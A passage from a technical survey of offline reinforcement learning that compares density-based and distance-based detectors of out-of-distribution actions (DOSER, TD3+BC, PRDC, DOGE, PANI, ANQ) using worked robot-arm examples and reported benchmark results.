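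Suppose the output can change by at most 5 for each unit of change in the noise. Crossing from −0.6 to 0.6 then takes up a strip of noise at least 0.24 wide. If the sampler produces both routes equally often, that strip lies in the middle of the bell curve, and about 10 percent of the samples fall in the gap. Reducing this to 1 percent requires a maximum rate of about 48 instead of 5. A sampler can avoid the problem by giving nearly all its noise to one route, but it then loses the other. Datres and colleagues prove more generally that the number of modes that can each receive more than a given share of the samples is limited by the map's steepness divided by the distance between modes. Diffusion and flow models reach high steepness by stretching the noise over many steps, mostly near the end. Training methods that smooth the network can help a critic, but they make this steepness harder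 for a sampler to reach.

Datres and colleagues tested the trade-off with a flow policy that took one image and output a whole route past obstacles. On tasks with two and four possible routes, the map was steep between modes, with measured rates of 7.9 and 17.7 times the distance between them, and the policy succeeded 100 and 99 percent of the time. On two tasks with sixteen routes, the rates were 2.6 and 1.7, and about half of the noise between modes decoded to invalid routes. Success fell to 47 and 41 percent, even though the policy produced nearly all sixteen routes. Plain regression scored 0 on all four tasks. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) points out that greater flexibility can also raise the amount of data needed.

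### How much multimodality matters

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, dispute the common view that generative robot policies succeed because they capture several modes. They compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 imitation benchmarks, using the same networks for both because earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a better one. For regression, they set the noise input to zero. Flow was more than 5 percent better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that demand precision, such as hanging a tool on a stand.

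They then looked for separate modes in the trained flow policies. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side, they sampled actions at the point of symmetry and found one cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should make the policy fail badly if the samples form separate clusters. Success fell only from 97 to 95 percent on Push-T and from 80 to 76 percent on the tool task.

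A third test removed randomness from the demonstrations by collecting new ones from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero. Flow still beat regression, 72 to 64 percent, which Pan and colleagues take as evidence that hidden modes don't explain the difference. But the scores on the original human data were 78 and 58 percent, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Varied human behavior could therefore explain a good part of the original gap, though the new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate in other ways.

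Their alternative explanation is that the flow policy refines its action in several steps and trains with noise at those steps. On most tasks, a two-step policy with both features matched the flow policy without trying to learn a distribution. They also suggest that modes are hard to find because observations have so many dimensions, and demonstrations are so few, that the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A regression policy can then go left in one state and right in a slightly different one without averaging the two actions.

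Datres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by estimating the number of modes directly. They grouped the actions that followed similar observations, which gave close to the true number on their synthetic tasks. Push-T averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 modes per state, and the most varied simulated benchmark, a kitchen, averaged only 1.2. For a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the estimate was between 1.5 and 2.3, depending on how many future actions they counted. On that task, a regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a policy that used only one grasp succeeded 85 percent of the time.

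So averaging across modes can ruin an imitator, but losing a mode often does it little harm. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that ordinary diffusion policies drop modes during training, and restored them by changing how training pairs noise with actions. With this change, success stayed about the same on simulated tasks with two modes, but fell from 75 to 60 percent on one real-robot task and from 100 to 90 percent on another.

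Pan and colleagues studied only imitation and left open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning. A missing mode can hurt an offline agent more, because the log may mix skilled and unskilled behavior and the critic is supposed to pick the better one. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained diffusion policies often concentrate on a single mode per observation, and attributes this to how people build the training datasets. If the missing mode is the better route around the box, reranking the samples cannot recover it, and a detector built on the same model may flag that route as out of distribution.

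## Where learned density models fail as support detectors

A behavior model can capture every mode in the log and still be a poor detector. Maximum likelihood training evaluates the model only on logged actions, but a detector has to score actions that aren't in the log. Some of the resulting errors come from an imperfect fit, but others would occur even if the fit were perfect.

### One threshold for a narrow state and a broad one

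Suppose the arm sometimes passes its gripper through a slot in a rack and sometimes moves it over an empty table. At the slot, operators keep the sideways velocity between −0.01 and 0.01 in 99 percent of cases. The other 1 percent are slips that scrape the rack, with velocities spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.02. Over the table, any velocity is fine, and the operators' choices are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

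| Action | True density | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pass through the slot | 49.5 | accept | accept |
| Slip at the slot | 1.0 | accept | flag |
| Any velocity over the table | 0.5 | accept | flag |

No single threshold works in both states. A threshold must be at least 1 to flag the slips, but it then also flags everything the operators do over the table. The problem gets worse with more motors, because the densities can differ by a larger factor. The slot's normal range is 100 times narrower than the table's, so if six motors all needed that precision, typical densities in the two states would differ by a factor of about $10^{12}$.

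Singh and colleagues argue that a method should choose how closely to follow the behavior policy in each state. A detector's threshold should also vary by state. One way is to draw many actions from the behavior model in the current state and set the threshold at the density that 99 percent of them exceed. This would flag the slips at the slot and accept nearly every action over the table. However, it always treats the 1 percent of actions with the lowest density as out of distribution, even if they are the best ones.

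### Density depends on the units

Density is probability per unit of action, so it changes with the units. If the log recorded velocity from −100 to 100 instead of −1 to 1, every density would fall by a factor of 100. The threshold could fall with it, and nothing would change. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a nonlinear change of units also changes which actions look typical. For an invertible function $f$ of a single number, the new density is

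$$p_{\text{new}}(f(a)) = \frac{p(a)}{|f'(a)|}.$$

Suppose the log recorded the square of the speed, with a sign for direction. Over the table, a velocity of 0.1 would then have a density of 2.5, and a velocity of 0.9 would have a density of 0.28, even though operators choose both equally often. A detector that flags densities below 1 would flag every movement faster than 0.25.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, any distribution can be made uniform by a change of coordinates, after which density no longer separates typical points from outliers. Other changes can give each point almost any chosen density. They conclude that even a perfect density model can't define outliers without an explicit assumption about which coordinates matter.

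The argument is weaker when support means any nonzero density. An action with zero density keeps zero density under any smooth, invertible change of units, and Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere. The problem arises because a working detector needs a threshold above zero. Engineers also don't choose action units at random, and the critic generalizes in the same coordinates, so closeness in those units may help indicate where its estimates are accurate.

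### Loose bounds, leaks and rare actions

How far a CVAE's lower bound $\ell(s,a)$ falls short of its log density depends on the action:

$$\log p(a\mid s) - \ell(s,a) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid a,s)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution of codes for the action and $p(z\mid a,s)$ is the distribution the decoder implies. If two actions have equal density but shortfalls of 0.1 and 2 nats, the second's estimated density is 6.7 times lower. The encoder is trained mostly on common actions, so the shortfall is probably larger on rare ones, which pushes their estimates toward the threshold.

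An ablation in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests that errors in the density estimate affect returns. SPOT's penalty worked better in most environments with a diffusion estimate of the density than with a CVAE's bound. OSC's step penalty, which needs an accurate density near the threshold, often did poorly with the CVAE. The diffusion estimate also comes from a bound, so it is more accurate than the CVAE's but still not exact.

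Zhang and colleagues compared the flow model in their method, CPED, with a variational autoencoder on a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The average log-likelihood was −2.89 for the true distribution, −24.18 for the flow's samples and −140.83 for the autoencoder's. If these figures are log-likelihoods under the true distribution, the flow's samples typically lay almost 7 standard deviations from the center and the autoencoder's about 17. A working autoencoder should fit a single Gaussian far better than that, so the test may reflect poor training more than a limit of the method. The comparison also rates samples the models generated, whereas a detector needs correct densities for actions proposed by another source.

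Smooth models also assign probability to the gaps between modes, and the density there can exceed that of a rare route. In the wide-box example, imagine that 99 percent of the operators steer left at about −0.8 and 1 percent steer right at about 0.8. If the model learns both routes in the right proportions but blurs them, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, it assigns a higher density to 0, which lies between the routes, than to 0.8.

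| Velocity | True density | Blurred model's density |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8, the common route | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0, into the box | 0.00000000000005 | 0.038 |
| 0.8, the rare route | 0.04 | 0.013 |

The model's density is almost three times as high for hitting the box as for the rare route on the right, so no threshold on that density can accept the route and still flag the collision.

### States the log never visited

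A learned conditional density $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ can be sharply peaked in states that are missing from the dataset. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted Gaussian policy networks to demonstrations, including some of a simulated hand opening a door. The predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where the lack of data should have made it large. It also kept falling during training. Maximum likelihood evaluates the density only at logged states, so the training objective doesn't penalize low variance elsewhere.

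Suppose that in an unfamiliar state the network predicts a mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The density at 0.3 is about 40, so the detector accepts that action with great confidence. At 0.4 the density is effectively zero, so the detector flags it. Neither result has any data behind it. A log-density penalty has the same problem, because it pulls the actor toward the predicted mean $\mu$ with a strength proportional to

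$$\frac{|a-\mu|}{\sigma^2}.$$

When a Gaussian's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the gradient of its log density at an action 0.1 from the mean grows in magnitude from 10 to 1,000. Rudner and colleagues argue that a minimum variance would stop this growth, but that the gradient would still pull the actor toward a poor guess.

They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose predicted variance grows with distance from the data, and learning improved. Their agents continued to learn online, where a wide distribution leaves useful room to explore. Offline, the wider distribution would weaken a log-density penalty in the states where the critic is least reliable. A density threshold would work better, because once the standard deviation exceeds 0.4, even the peak density is below 1. A threshold of 1 then flags every action, and the system can hand over to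 an operator.

### Reconstruction error as a score

Wang and colleagues designed DOSER to avoid density estimates. They train one diffusion model on logged actions given the state and another on logged states. The score of an action $a$ is the first model's error in restoring it after adding noise. With a noise level $\sigma$ drawn at random and a single pass through the denoising network $f$, that error is

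$$E(s,a) = \big\lVert a - f(a + \sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma,\ s)\big\rVert, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

A network trained on logged actions should restore familiar actions and pull unfamiliar ones toward the data. DOSER scores states the same way with a second model. It sets both thresholds at percentiles of the errors on the training set.

This score tracks density closely. On points spread evenly over a mixture of four bell curves, its correlation with the true negative log-likelihood was 0.97. On a HalfCheetah dataset, where the true density is unknown, its correlation with a CVAE's estimate was 0.78. It will therefore also tend to give high errors to rare but valid actions.

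Denoising error doesn't solve the problem of narrow and broad states either. With an ideal denoiser and a noise level of 0.5, a velocity of 0.3 at the slot, which would drive the gripper into the rack, has an error of about 0.3. Over the table, more than a third of the operators' own actions have a larger error, because many velocities are plausible there and the denoiser can't tell which one the noise has hidden. If both states are common in the log, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the logged actions' errors accepts the velocity that would cause the crash.

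The noise level also affects whether the detector catches actions between modes. In the original box example, with half the operators on each side, a velocity of 0 is a collision course. At a noise level of 0.3, the 99th percentile of logged errors is about 0.4, and a detector with that threshold and an ideal denoiser flags the collision course about 80 percent of the time. At 0.5, the noise sometimes moves a logged action across the gap, and the denoiser restores it to the wrong route. Those mistakes raise the threshold to about 1.4. A velocity of 0 is only 0.8 from either route, so the detector never flags it. DOSER draws its noise levels at random from a distribution centered on 0.5, for actions that typically range from −1 to 1.

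### The detection tests

Wang and colleagues first tested the score on a line from −10 to 10. The agent chooses a step between −1 and 1, and its reward is higher the closer it is to 0. They generated 500,000 "expert" transitions by adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to the best step, and 500,000 "medium" ones with noise of up to 0.5. Then they mapped four scores over all positions and steps:

- DOSER's reconstruction error.
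- The disagreement among five networks trained to predict the next position.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a Q-network 20 times with random units switched off and measures the spread of its outputs.
- The reconstruction error of a CVAE.

The diffusion score separated logged from unlogged steps across the whole map. The CVAE was second best, and the ensemble often scored unlogged steps as in-distribution.

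Wang and colleagues say the ensemble fails because it mixes uncertainty from lack of data with randomness in the environment. Another explanation is that the task is too simple for this comparison. If the next position is just the old one plus the step, all five networks can learn the rule and agree on correct predictions far from the data. The ensemble then measures whether the prediction is uncertain, not whether the step is in the dataset. The task also has only one cluster of good steps at almost every position, so it doesn't test the gaps between modes.

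On D4RL's locomotion tasks, they report that the diffusion score detected OOD actions better than the CVAE's on every dataset they tried, though they show this comparison only in graphs. They attribute the difference to the CVAE's overly smooth reconstructions. In another test, they trained the diffusion model on one dataset and scored 5,000 pairs from another dataset for the same robot. Errors were higher on the second dataset each time, but the labels are questionable. For HalfCheetah, they treated the medium data as in-distribution and the medium-expert data as OOD. As Ghasemipour and colleagues note, the medium-expert data include the medium data, so about half of the pairs labeled OOD come from the dataset the model was trained on.

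The clearest figures come from synthetic actions. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 logged pairs, added Gaussian noise to the actions, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on logged data. The detector wrongly flagged 43 of the 5,000 unaltered actions. The last column below is the chance that a randomly chosen altered action scores higher than a randomly chosen logged one.

| Scale of added noise | Altered actions flagged | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
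|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 96.4% |
| 1.0 | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

The larger disturbances are easy to detect. Actions in these tasks run from −1 to 1, and noise of scale 5 pushes a motor command of 0 outside that range 84 percent of the time. A policy limited to that range would never propose such an action. At a scale of 0.5, a quarter of the full range, the detector misses two in five disturbed actions. Wang and colleagues did not test smaller disturbances.

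An actor favors actions that the critic overrates, which random noise does not, so a 58 percent detection rate on random actions doesn't bound the rate on actions an actor chooses. The equal mix of logged and altered actions also raises the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, which was 98.5 percent at the smallest noise. If only 1 percent of proposed actions were OOD, about 41 percent of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

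### Sorting flagged actions into beneficial and harmful

DOSER chooses between a penalty and a bonus for each flagged action with the help of a dynamics model, a network trained on the log to predict the next state:

1. Predict the next state $s'_\pi$ after the flagged action.
2. Draw ten actions from the behavior model, keep the one with the highest Q-value, $a^*$, and predict its next state $s'_{*}$.
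3. Call the flagged action beneficial if $s'_\pi$ passes the state detector and its estimated value $V(s'_\pi)$ is at least $V(s'_{*})$. Otherwise call it harmful.

The critic's loss then pulls the flagged action's Q-value toward

$$\begin{cases} Q_{\min} & \text{if harmful,}\\ 0.9\,\big(Q(s,a^*) + V(s'_\pi) - V(s'_{*})\big) & \text{if beneficial,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest return the task allows, about −366 for HalfCheetah. The comparison ignores the reward for the action itself. A violent movement that reaches a good state can count as beneficial even if the task charges for effort.

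DOSER's sorting of actions depends on how well its dynamics model is trained. When Wang and colleagues stopped training that model at 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 100,000, returns fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tried. On the medium-replay data, DOSER could do worse with a poorly trained model than with no sorting. They also tried treating an action as harmful whenever five dynamics models gave conflicting predictions of its result. This filtered out less than 5 percent of actions and brought no noticeable gain, which they took as a sign that the model generalizes well to moderately unfamiliar actions. But networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

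The higher Q-values of the actions that DOSER labels beneficial are weak evidence that those actions are better, because DOSER selects them using its own value estimates and then trains the critic to assign them high values.

An ablation on nine locomotion datasets measured the effect on returns:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uniform penalty on every flagged action | 91.6 |
| Penalty on harmful actions only | 92.1 |
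| Penalty on harmful actions and bonus for beneficial ones | 93.2 |

The sorting and the bonus together added 1.6 points. The largest gain, from 58.8 to 63.0, came on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where the mostly mediocre behavior leaves the most room for improvement. On several other datasets, the change was no larger than the variation between the four seeds.

DOSER's average of 91.6 is weaker evidence that diffusion models detect OOD actions well than Wang and colleagues take it to be. In their results table, SVR, an earlier method that penalizes all actions outside a support estimated by a CVAE, averages 91.4. DOSER's code builds partly on SVR's, so replacing the CVAE with a much better detector seems to have added about 0.2 points. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a fair test, which the ablation doesn't include, would put a CVAE's score into DOSER and change nothing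 else.

DOSER's advantage was larger on some other data. On the random datasets, it scored 32.8 for HalfCheetah and 31.2 for Hopper, compared with 28.8 and 20.4 for the best of ten earlier methods. On Walker2d's random data, it scored only 3.5. On two datasets for a simulated hand manipulating a pen, it averaged 83.6, compared with 72.7 for the next best method, though one of the two scores had a standard deviation of 14.7.

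### Choosing the threshold

DOSER's settings vary by dataset. The threshold is the 99th percentile on most locomotion data, but the 80th on the expert and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and as low as the 60th for the pen task. The penalty weight is 50 times larger on the expert and medium-expert locomotion data than on the rest. Wang and colleagues explain that narrow data need a strict threshold to catch actions just outside the support, but that such a threshold flags too many ordinary actions on varied data.

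At the 80th percentile, the detector flags one in five of the log's own actions, and at the 60th it flags two in five. These thresholds make sense for raising returns, but a flag no longer means that the action is missing from the log. Someone with only the log would also struggle to choose these thresholds, since Wang and colleagues compared them by their returns in the simulator.

Other density methods are just as sensitive to the threshold. On medium Walker2d data, OSC did best with a moderate threshold. A loose one admitted rare actions with unreliable Q-values, and a strict one excluded good actions. Zhang and colleagues consider a quantile of the behavior density hard to set when actions have many dimensions, so CPED uses the average likelihood of each training batch as its threshold. On most locomotion tasks, this gave higher returns than fixing the log-density threshold at zero, and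 the fixed threshold also made learning volatile. Zero is an arbitrary cutoff because it corresponds to a density of 1 in whatever units the actions use.

The right threshold also depends on how well the behavior model fits, which is hard to check from the log. In the EMaQ experiments, the two behavior models imitated the data equally well but led to very different results. The autoregressive model, which gave EMaQ the better results, also helped BEAR match and sometimes clearly exceed its published scores. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't consider autoregressive models inherently better, but they conclude that the behavior model deserves more care than it usually gets.

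The number of bins in a density model can affect whether it detects unsupported actions. The autoregressive model used by Ghasemipour and colleagues at first divided each action dimension into 40 equal bins, each 0.05 wide over a range from −1 to 1. Normal velocities at the slot span only 0.02, so a single bin could contain both the normal passes and the slips, and the model would give them the same density. For their harder tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues doubled the number of bins to 80, which they describe as the most important change they made to the model.

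## Scoring actions by distance to the dataset

A detector can compare a proposed action directly with the logged data, without a behavior model. This assumes that the critic's estimates are most reliable near the state-action pairs it was trained on, so a large distance from those pairs suggests that the estimated value may be wrong.

### The distance to one logged action

The simplest score is the squared distance to the one action that the log records in the sampled state. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added it to the actor's objective in TD3 and called the result TD3+BC:

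$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha\,\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\bar Q} - \lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\right].$$

As in SPOT's loss, $\bar Q$ is the average size of the Q-values in the batch and adjusts for the scale of the rewards. The weight $\alpha$ is 2.5. On 15 locomotion datasets, TD3+BC scored 979 points in total and trained in 39 minutes, while the best rival scored 975 and took more than two hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presented it as a simple and strong baseline in 2026. However, in Fujimoto and Gu's tests, the returns of TD3+BC and the other offline methods varied widely between episodes, while those of a policy trained online were consistent.

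Averaged over the log, the distance term is the same squared-error loss that led to a collision in the wide-box example, where operators pass at about −0.8 or 0.8. If the critic's value for a clean pass equals the batch average, the collision scores higher on the objective whenever its critic value is above about 74 percent of the value for a clean pass.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also subtracted the distance in the critic's target, with its own weight:

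$$y = r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',a') - \beta_2\,\lVert a'-a'_{\mathcal D}\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $a'_{\mathcal D}$ is the action that the log records in the next state. Their method, ReBRAC, averaged 81.2 on locomotion and 76.8 in AntMaze, compared with 70.3 and 28.7 for a carefully tuned TD3+BC. They also used deeper networks, layer normalization in the critic, and a discount factor of 0.999 in AntMaze, which they found vital there, so the second penalty can't take all the credit.

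### The nearest logged pair

Ran and colleagues let the actor imitate an action from a different state. Their method, PRDC, scores an action by its distance to the nearest pair anywhere in the log:

$$d_\beta(s,a) = \min_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in\mathcal{D}} \sqrt{\beta^2\lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2 + \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}.$$

At each training step, PRDC takes the actor's proposed action in a logged state, finds the nearest state-action pair in the dataset, and adds the distance to that pair to the actor's loss. Training therefore raises the Q-value while pulling the proposal toward that pair's action. Using only the nearest pair preserves separate modes, so a proposal of 0.6 moves toward the passes on the right and is unaffected by those on the left. When Ran and colleagues instead used the average action of several neighbors, results stayed the same or got worse.

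The weight $\beta$ determines how much a difference in state adds to the distance. When $\beta$ is very large, every other state is too far, so the nearest pair is the logged transition itself and PRDC imitates the log. When $\beta$ is very small, any action that appears anywhere in the log counts as familiar. On medium Hopper data, values from 1 to 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did badly.

Ran and colleagues built a task that shows how borrowing actions from other states can help. An agent on a line of 102 cells must move right almost every time to reach the goal within 105 steps. In the hardest dataset, all the moves logged in even-numbered cells go left, as do 99 percent of those in odd-numbered cells. PRDC still learned to go right everywhere. With $\beta=1$, an action of 0.9 in an even cell is at a distance of 1.9 from the action logged there but only about 1 from a move to the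 right in the next cell. A strict support constraint would have forbidden the best action in half of the cells.

The same borrowing can be dangerous when a small difference in state changes which action is safe. Suppose the log also contains runs in which the box stood just clear of the path, a difference of only 0.1 in the state, and operators drove straight on. With $\beta=2$, driving straight into the box is 0.2 from one of those runs and about 0.5 from the nearest pass, so PRDC pulls the actor into the box. With $\beta=10$, the difference in state counts as 1 and the nearest pair is a pass.

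Ran and colleagues also prove a bound on the Q-value. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, then

$$\lvert Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,\mu(s))\rvert \le \Big(\frac{K_\mu+2}{\beta}+1\Big)K_Q\,\epsilon,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is any action the behavior policy supports, and $K_\mu$ and $K_Q$ limit how fast that policy and the Q-function change. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the bound forces all supported actions in a state to have the same value. It therefore suits a log with essentially one way of acting in each state, which is not the case PRDC is meant for.

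Searching a million state-action pairs at every step would be slow, so PRDC uses a KD-tree, which divides the data into nested regions, letting each search skip most of them. Average search time grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and PRDC trained faster than CQL on Hopper. But a Hopper pair has only 14 numbers, and with many dimensions a search can skip few regions. Ran and colleagues expect the search to become a bottleneck for image states or large datasets.

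### A learned distance function

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, avoid the search by training a network $g$ to predict distances. For each logged pair $(s,a)$, their method, DOGE, draws random actions $\hat a$ from the whole action range and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat a}\Big[\big(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert - g(s,\hat a)\big)^2\Big].$$

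The same random action can meet many different logged actions in similar states, so the best prediction is its average distance to them. That average has a lower bound:

$$g^*(s,\hat a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)}\lVert\hat a-a\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert\hat a - a_o(s)\rVert,$$

where $a_o(s)$ is the centroid, or mean, of the state's logged actions. The downhill direction of $g^*$ is the average of the unit vectors that point from $\hat a$ to each logged action. For an action outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the logged actions, this direction leads back toward the hull. DOGE maximizes the Q-value while keeping the average of $g$ below its average on logged pairs. A stricter limit, at the 30th percentile, left too little room for good actions.

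The hull includes the gap between modes, and the scores for the wide-box example show the consequence, assuming 1,000 logged actions in the same state:

| Score | 0, into the box | 0.8, a clean pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance, as in TD3+BC | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| Average distance, as in DOGE | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Distance to the nearest logged action | about 0.5 | under 0.001 |

DOGE's limit would be about 0.86, so the action that causes the collision would fall well within it. The gradient of DOGE's distance function wouldn't move that action toward either cluster, because the pulls from the two clusters cancel throughout the gap.

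Li and colleagues include the interior of the hull on purpose, because they found that critics interpolate well and extrapolate poorly. In their one-dimensional random walks, the critic's errors were small inside or near the hull and larger outside it. For very wide networks, they prove that the Q-values of a new pair $x$ and its nearest logged pair $x_{\mathcal D}$, a distance $d$ apart, satisfy

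$$\lvert Q(x)-Q(x_{\mathcal D})\rvert \le C\Big(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert,\lVert x_{\mathcal D}\rVert)}\,\sqrt{d}+2d\Big).$$

This limits how much the estimate changes between the two pairs, but the true value may change far more. In the random walks, reward rises steadily toward the destination, so interpolation works. At the box, a critic that interpolates between two good passes will rate the collision about as highly as the passes, and TD3+BC's threshold of 74 percent would not stop it.

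DOGE did well in a test where the value probably varies smoothly. Li and colleagues deleted the AntMaze data from two small areas on the way to the goal, both close to remaining trajectories. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL performed much worse after the deletion, while DOGE remained competitive. Because this test removes states, it gives little evidence about unlogged actions in familiar states.

### Which differences should count

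Any distance that includes the state depends on the units of the state's features. Recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes its squared differences about 3,300 times larger, and that joint would then determine which states count as near. Rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1 removes the dependence on units but treats every feature as equally important.

Suppose the arm's state has 10 useful features and 90 irrelevant ones, such as motor temperatures, all independent and rescaled in this way. Two random states would be about 13 apart on the irrelevant features alone, and even the nearest of a million states would be about 9 away. By comparison, the largest possible error on one motor's command is 2. With $\beta=1$, the nearest state-action pair to any action proposed in a logged state is then the pair logged there, so PRDC again becomes imitation.

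Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, learn a distance that reflects consequences. Two pairs are close if they earn similar rewards now and would go on to earn similar rewards under the same random actions:

$$d(s_1,a_1;s_2,a_2) = \lvert r_1-r_2\rvert + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[d(s_1',a';s_2',a')\big].$$

This distance is a *pseudometric*, meaning that two different state-action pairs can be at distance zero, for example if they differ only in motor temperatures that never affect the reward. For finite problems with deterministic outcomes, Dadashi and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to a single solution, as a Bellman backup does. In practice, they train a network to map each pair to a point so that the distances between points satisfy the equation. Their algorithm, PLOFF, then gives the actor and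 critic a bonus that shrinks with the distance to the nearest logged pair. To keep the search fast, it considers only pairs from similar states, which it finds in advance. Finding them took up to a couple of hours on about 50 processors for two million transitions.

The learned distance hardly improved on the ordinary one in their tests:

| Average score | No bonus | Euclidean distance | Learned distance |
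|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (12 datasets) | 7.3 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Simulated hand (12 datasets) | −0.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

Almost all of the gain came from using a distance at all. These states consist mostly of positions and velocities that matter to the task, so the comparison doesn't test states with many irrelevant features. Dadashi and colleagues expect a learned distance to matter more with camera images.

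Sparse rewards are a problem for this approach. The arm is rewarded only for the grasp, which random commands would almost never achieve. A collision and a clean pass would both be followed by a long run of zero rewards, so the learned distance between them would be close to zero. The update also uses random next actions, and the network has to extrapolate distances for any that are not in the log.

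### Penalties that grow with injected noise

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, use distance to create training examples for the critic. Their method, PANI, adds noise to a logged action $a$ to get $\tilde a$, and trains the critic at the noisy action:

$$Q(s,\tilde a) \;\to\; y(s,a,s') - \lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

The critic then has a target even where the log has no actions. When several logged actions could have produced the same noisy action, the critic learns the average of their targets, weighted by how likely each was to produce that noisy action. Oh and Lee prove that these averages are the correct Q-values for a modified problem, in which the agent's chosen action is replaced by one of the logged actions, usually a nearby one, and a penalty for the squared difference between the two is subtracted from the reward.

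This reliably ranks actions between modes below the modes themselves only when the noise is moderate. If the two clusters in the box example are simplified to single points at −0.8 and 0.8 with the same target $y$, the collision at 0 gets $y-0.64$ whatever the noise level. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a clean pass gets about $y-0.02$, so the critic ranks it well above the collision. With a standard deviation of 2, many noisy copies of the left route land on the right one, so a clean pass gets about $y-1.08$ and the critic ranks it below the collision. Very small noise avoids this reversal but rarely produces actions in the gap, so the critic still has to extrapolate their values.

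Oh and Lee describe the same trade-off and recommend noise with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their final version mixes many noise levels and adds some actions sampled uniformly from the whole action range. The penalty also has to suit the scale of the rewards. A deduction of 0.64 removes most of the value of a grasp, but it would make little difference in a task with Q-values in the hundreds.

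### Neighborhoods of logged actions

Mao and colleagues apply their neighborhood constraint to the maximum in the backup. In their method, ANQ, the radius varies between logged actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal C(s')}Q(s',a'), \qquad \mathcal C(s) = \big\{\tilde a : \lVert\tilde a-a\rVert \le \epsilon\,e^{-\alpha A(s,a)},\ (s,a)\in\mathcal D\big\}.$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the action's Q-value minus the estimated value of the state. With $\alpha=1$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 has a radius of $0.61\epsilon$, and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a radius of $1.65\epsilon$. So the search is wider around poor actions, which have more room for improvement, and narrower around good ones, which tend to come from tightly clustered expert data.

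ANQ carries out this backup in two parts. An auxiliary network shifts each logged action toward a higher Q-value, with a penalty on the size of the shift. A second network then estimates the highest value among the shifted actions in similar states, using a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty on the shift only approximates the radius, because the shift can keep growing wherever the critic's slope is steep enough to outweigh the penalty. When Mao and colleagues weakened the penalty, Q-values rose and in some runs diverged.

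Their theorem says when neighborhoods approximate the support. Fix a state, draw $n$ actions independently from the behavior policy, and surround each with a ball of radius $\epsilon$. If

$$n \ge \frac{1}{C_0(\epsilon/2)^d}\Big(\log\mathcal N(S,\epsilon/2)+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every supported action lies within $\epsilon$ of the balls and every action in the balls lies within $\epsilon$ of the support $S$. Here $d$ is the number of action dimensions, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover the support. The constant $C_0$ comes from an assumption that every small ball centered on a supported action contains enough probability. The support may still consist of separate clusters, so a small radius keeps the gap between them out of the backup.

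Halving the radius multiplies the required sample by at least $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. That factor is 64 for six dimensions and 131,072 for 17. If behavior were spread evenly over the full range of six motors, the formula would require over 15 billion actions from a single state for a radius of 0.2 and 95 percent confidence. A typical D4RL dataset has a million transitions in total. Although real behavior is usually more concentrated and the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, the gap is too large for the theorem to explain why ANQ works on those datasets. Much of its success must come from the critic's generalization across similar states.

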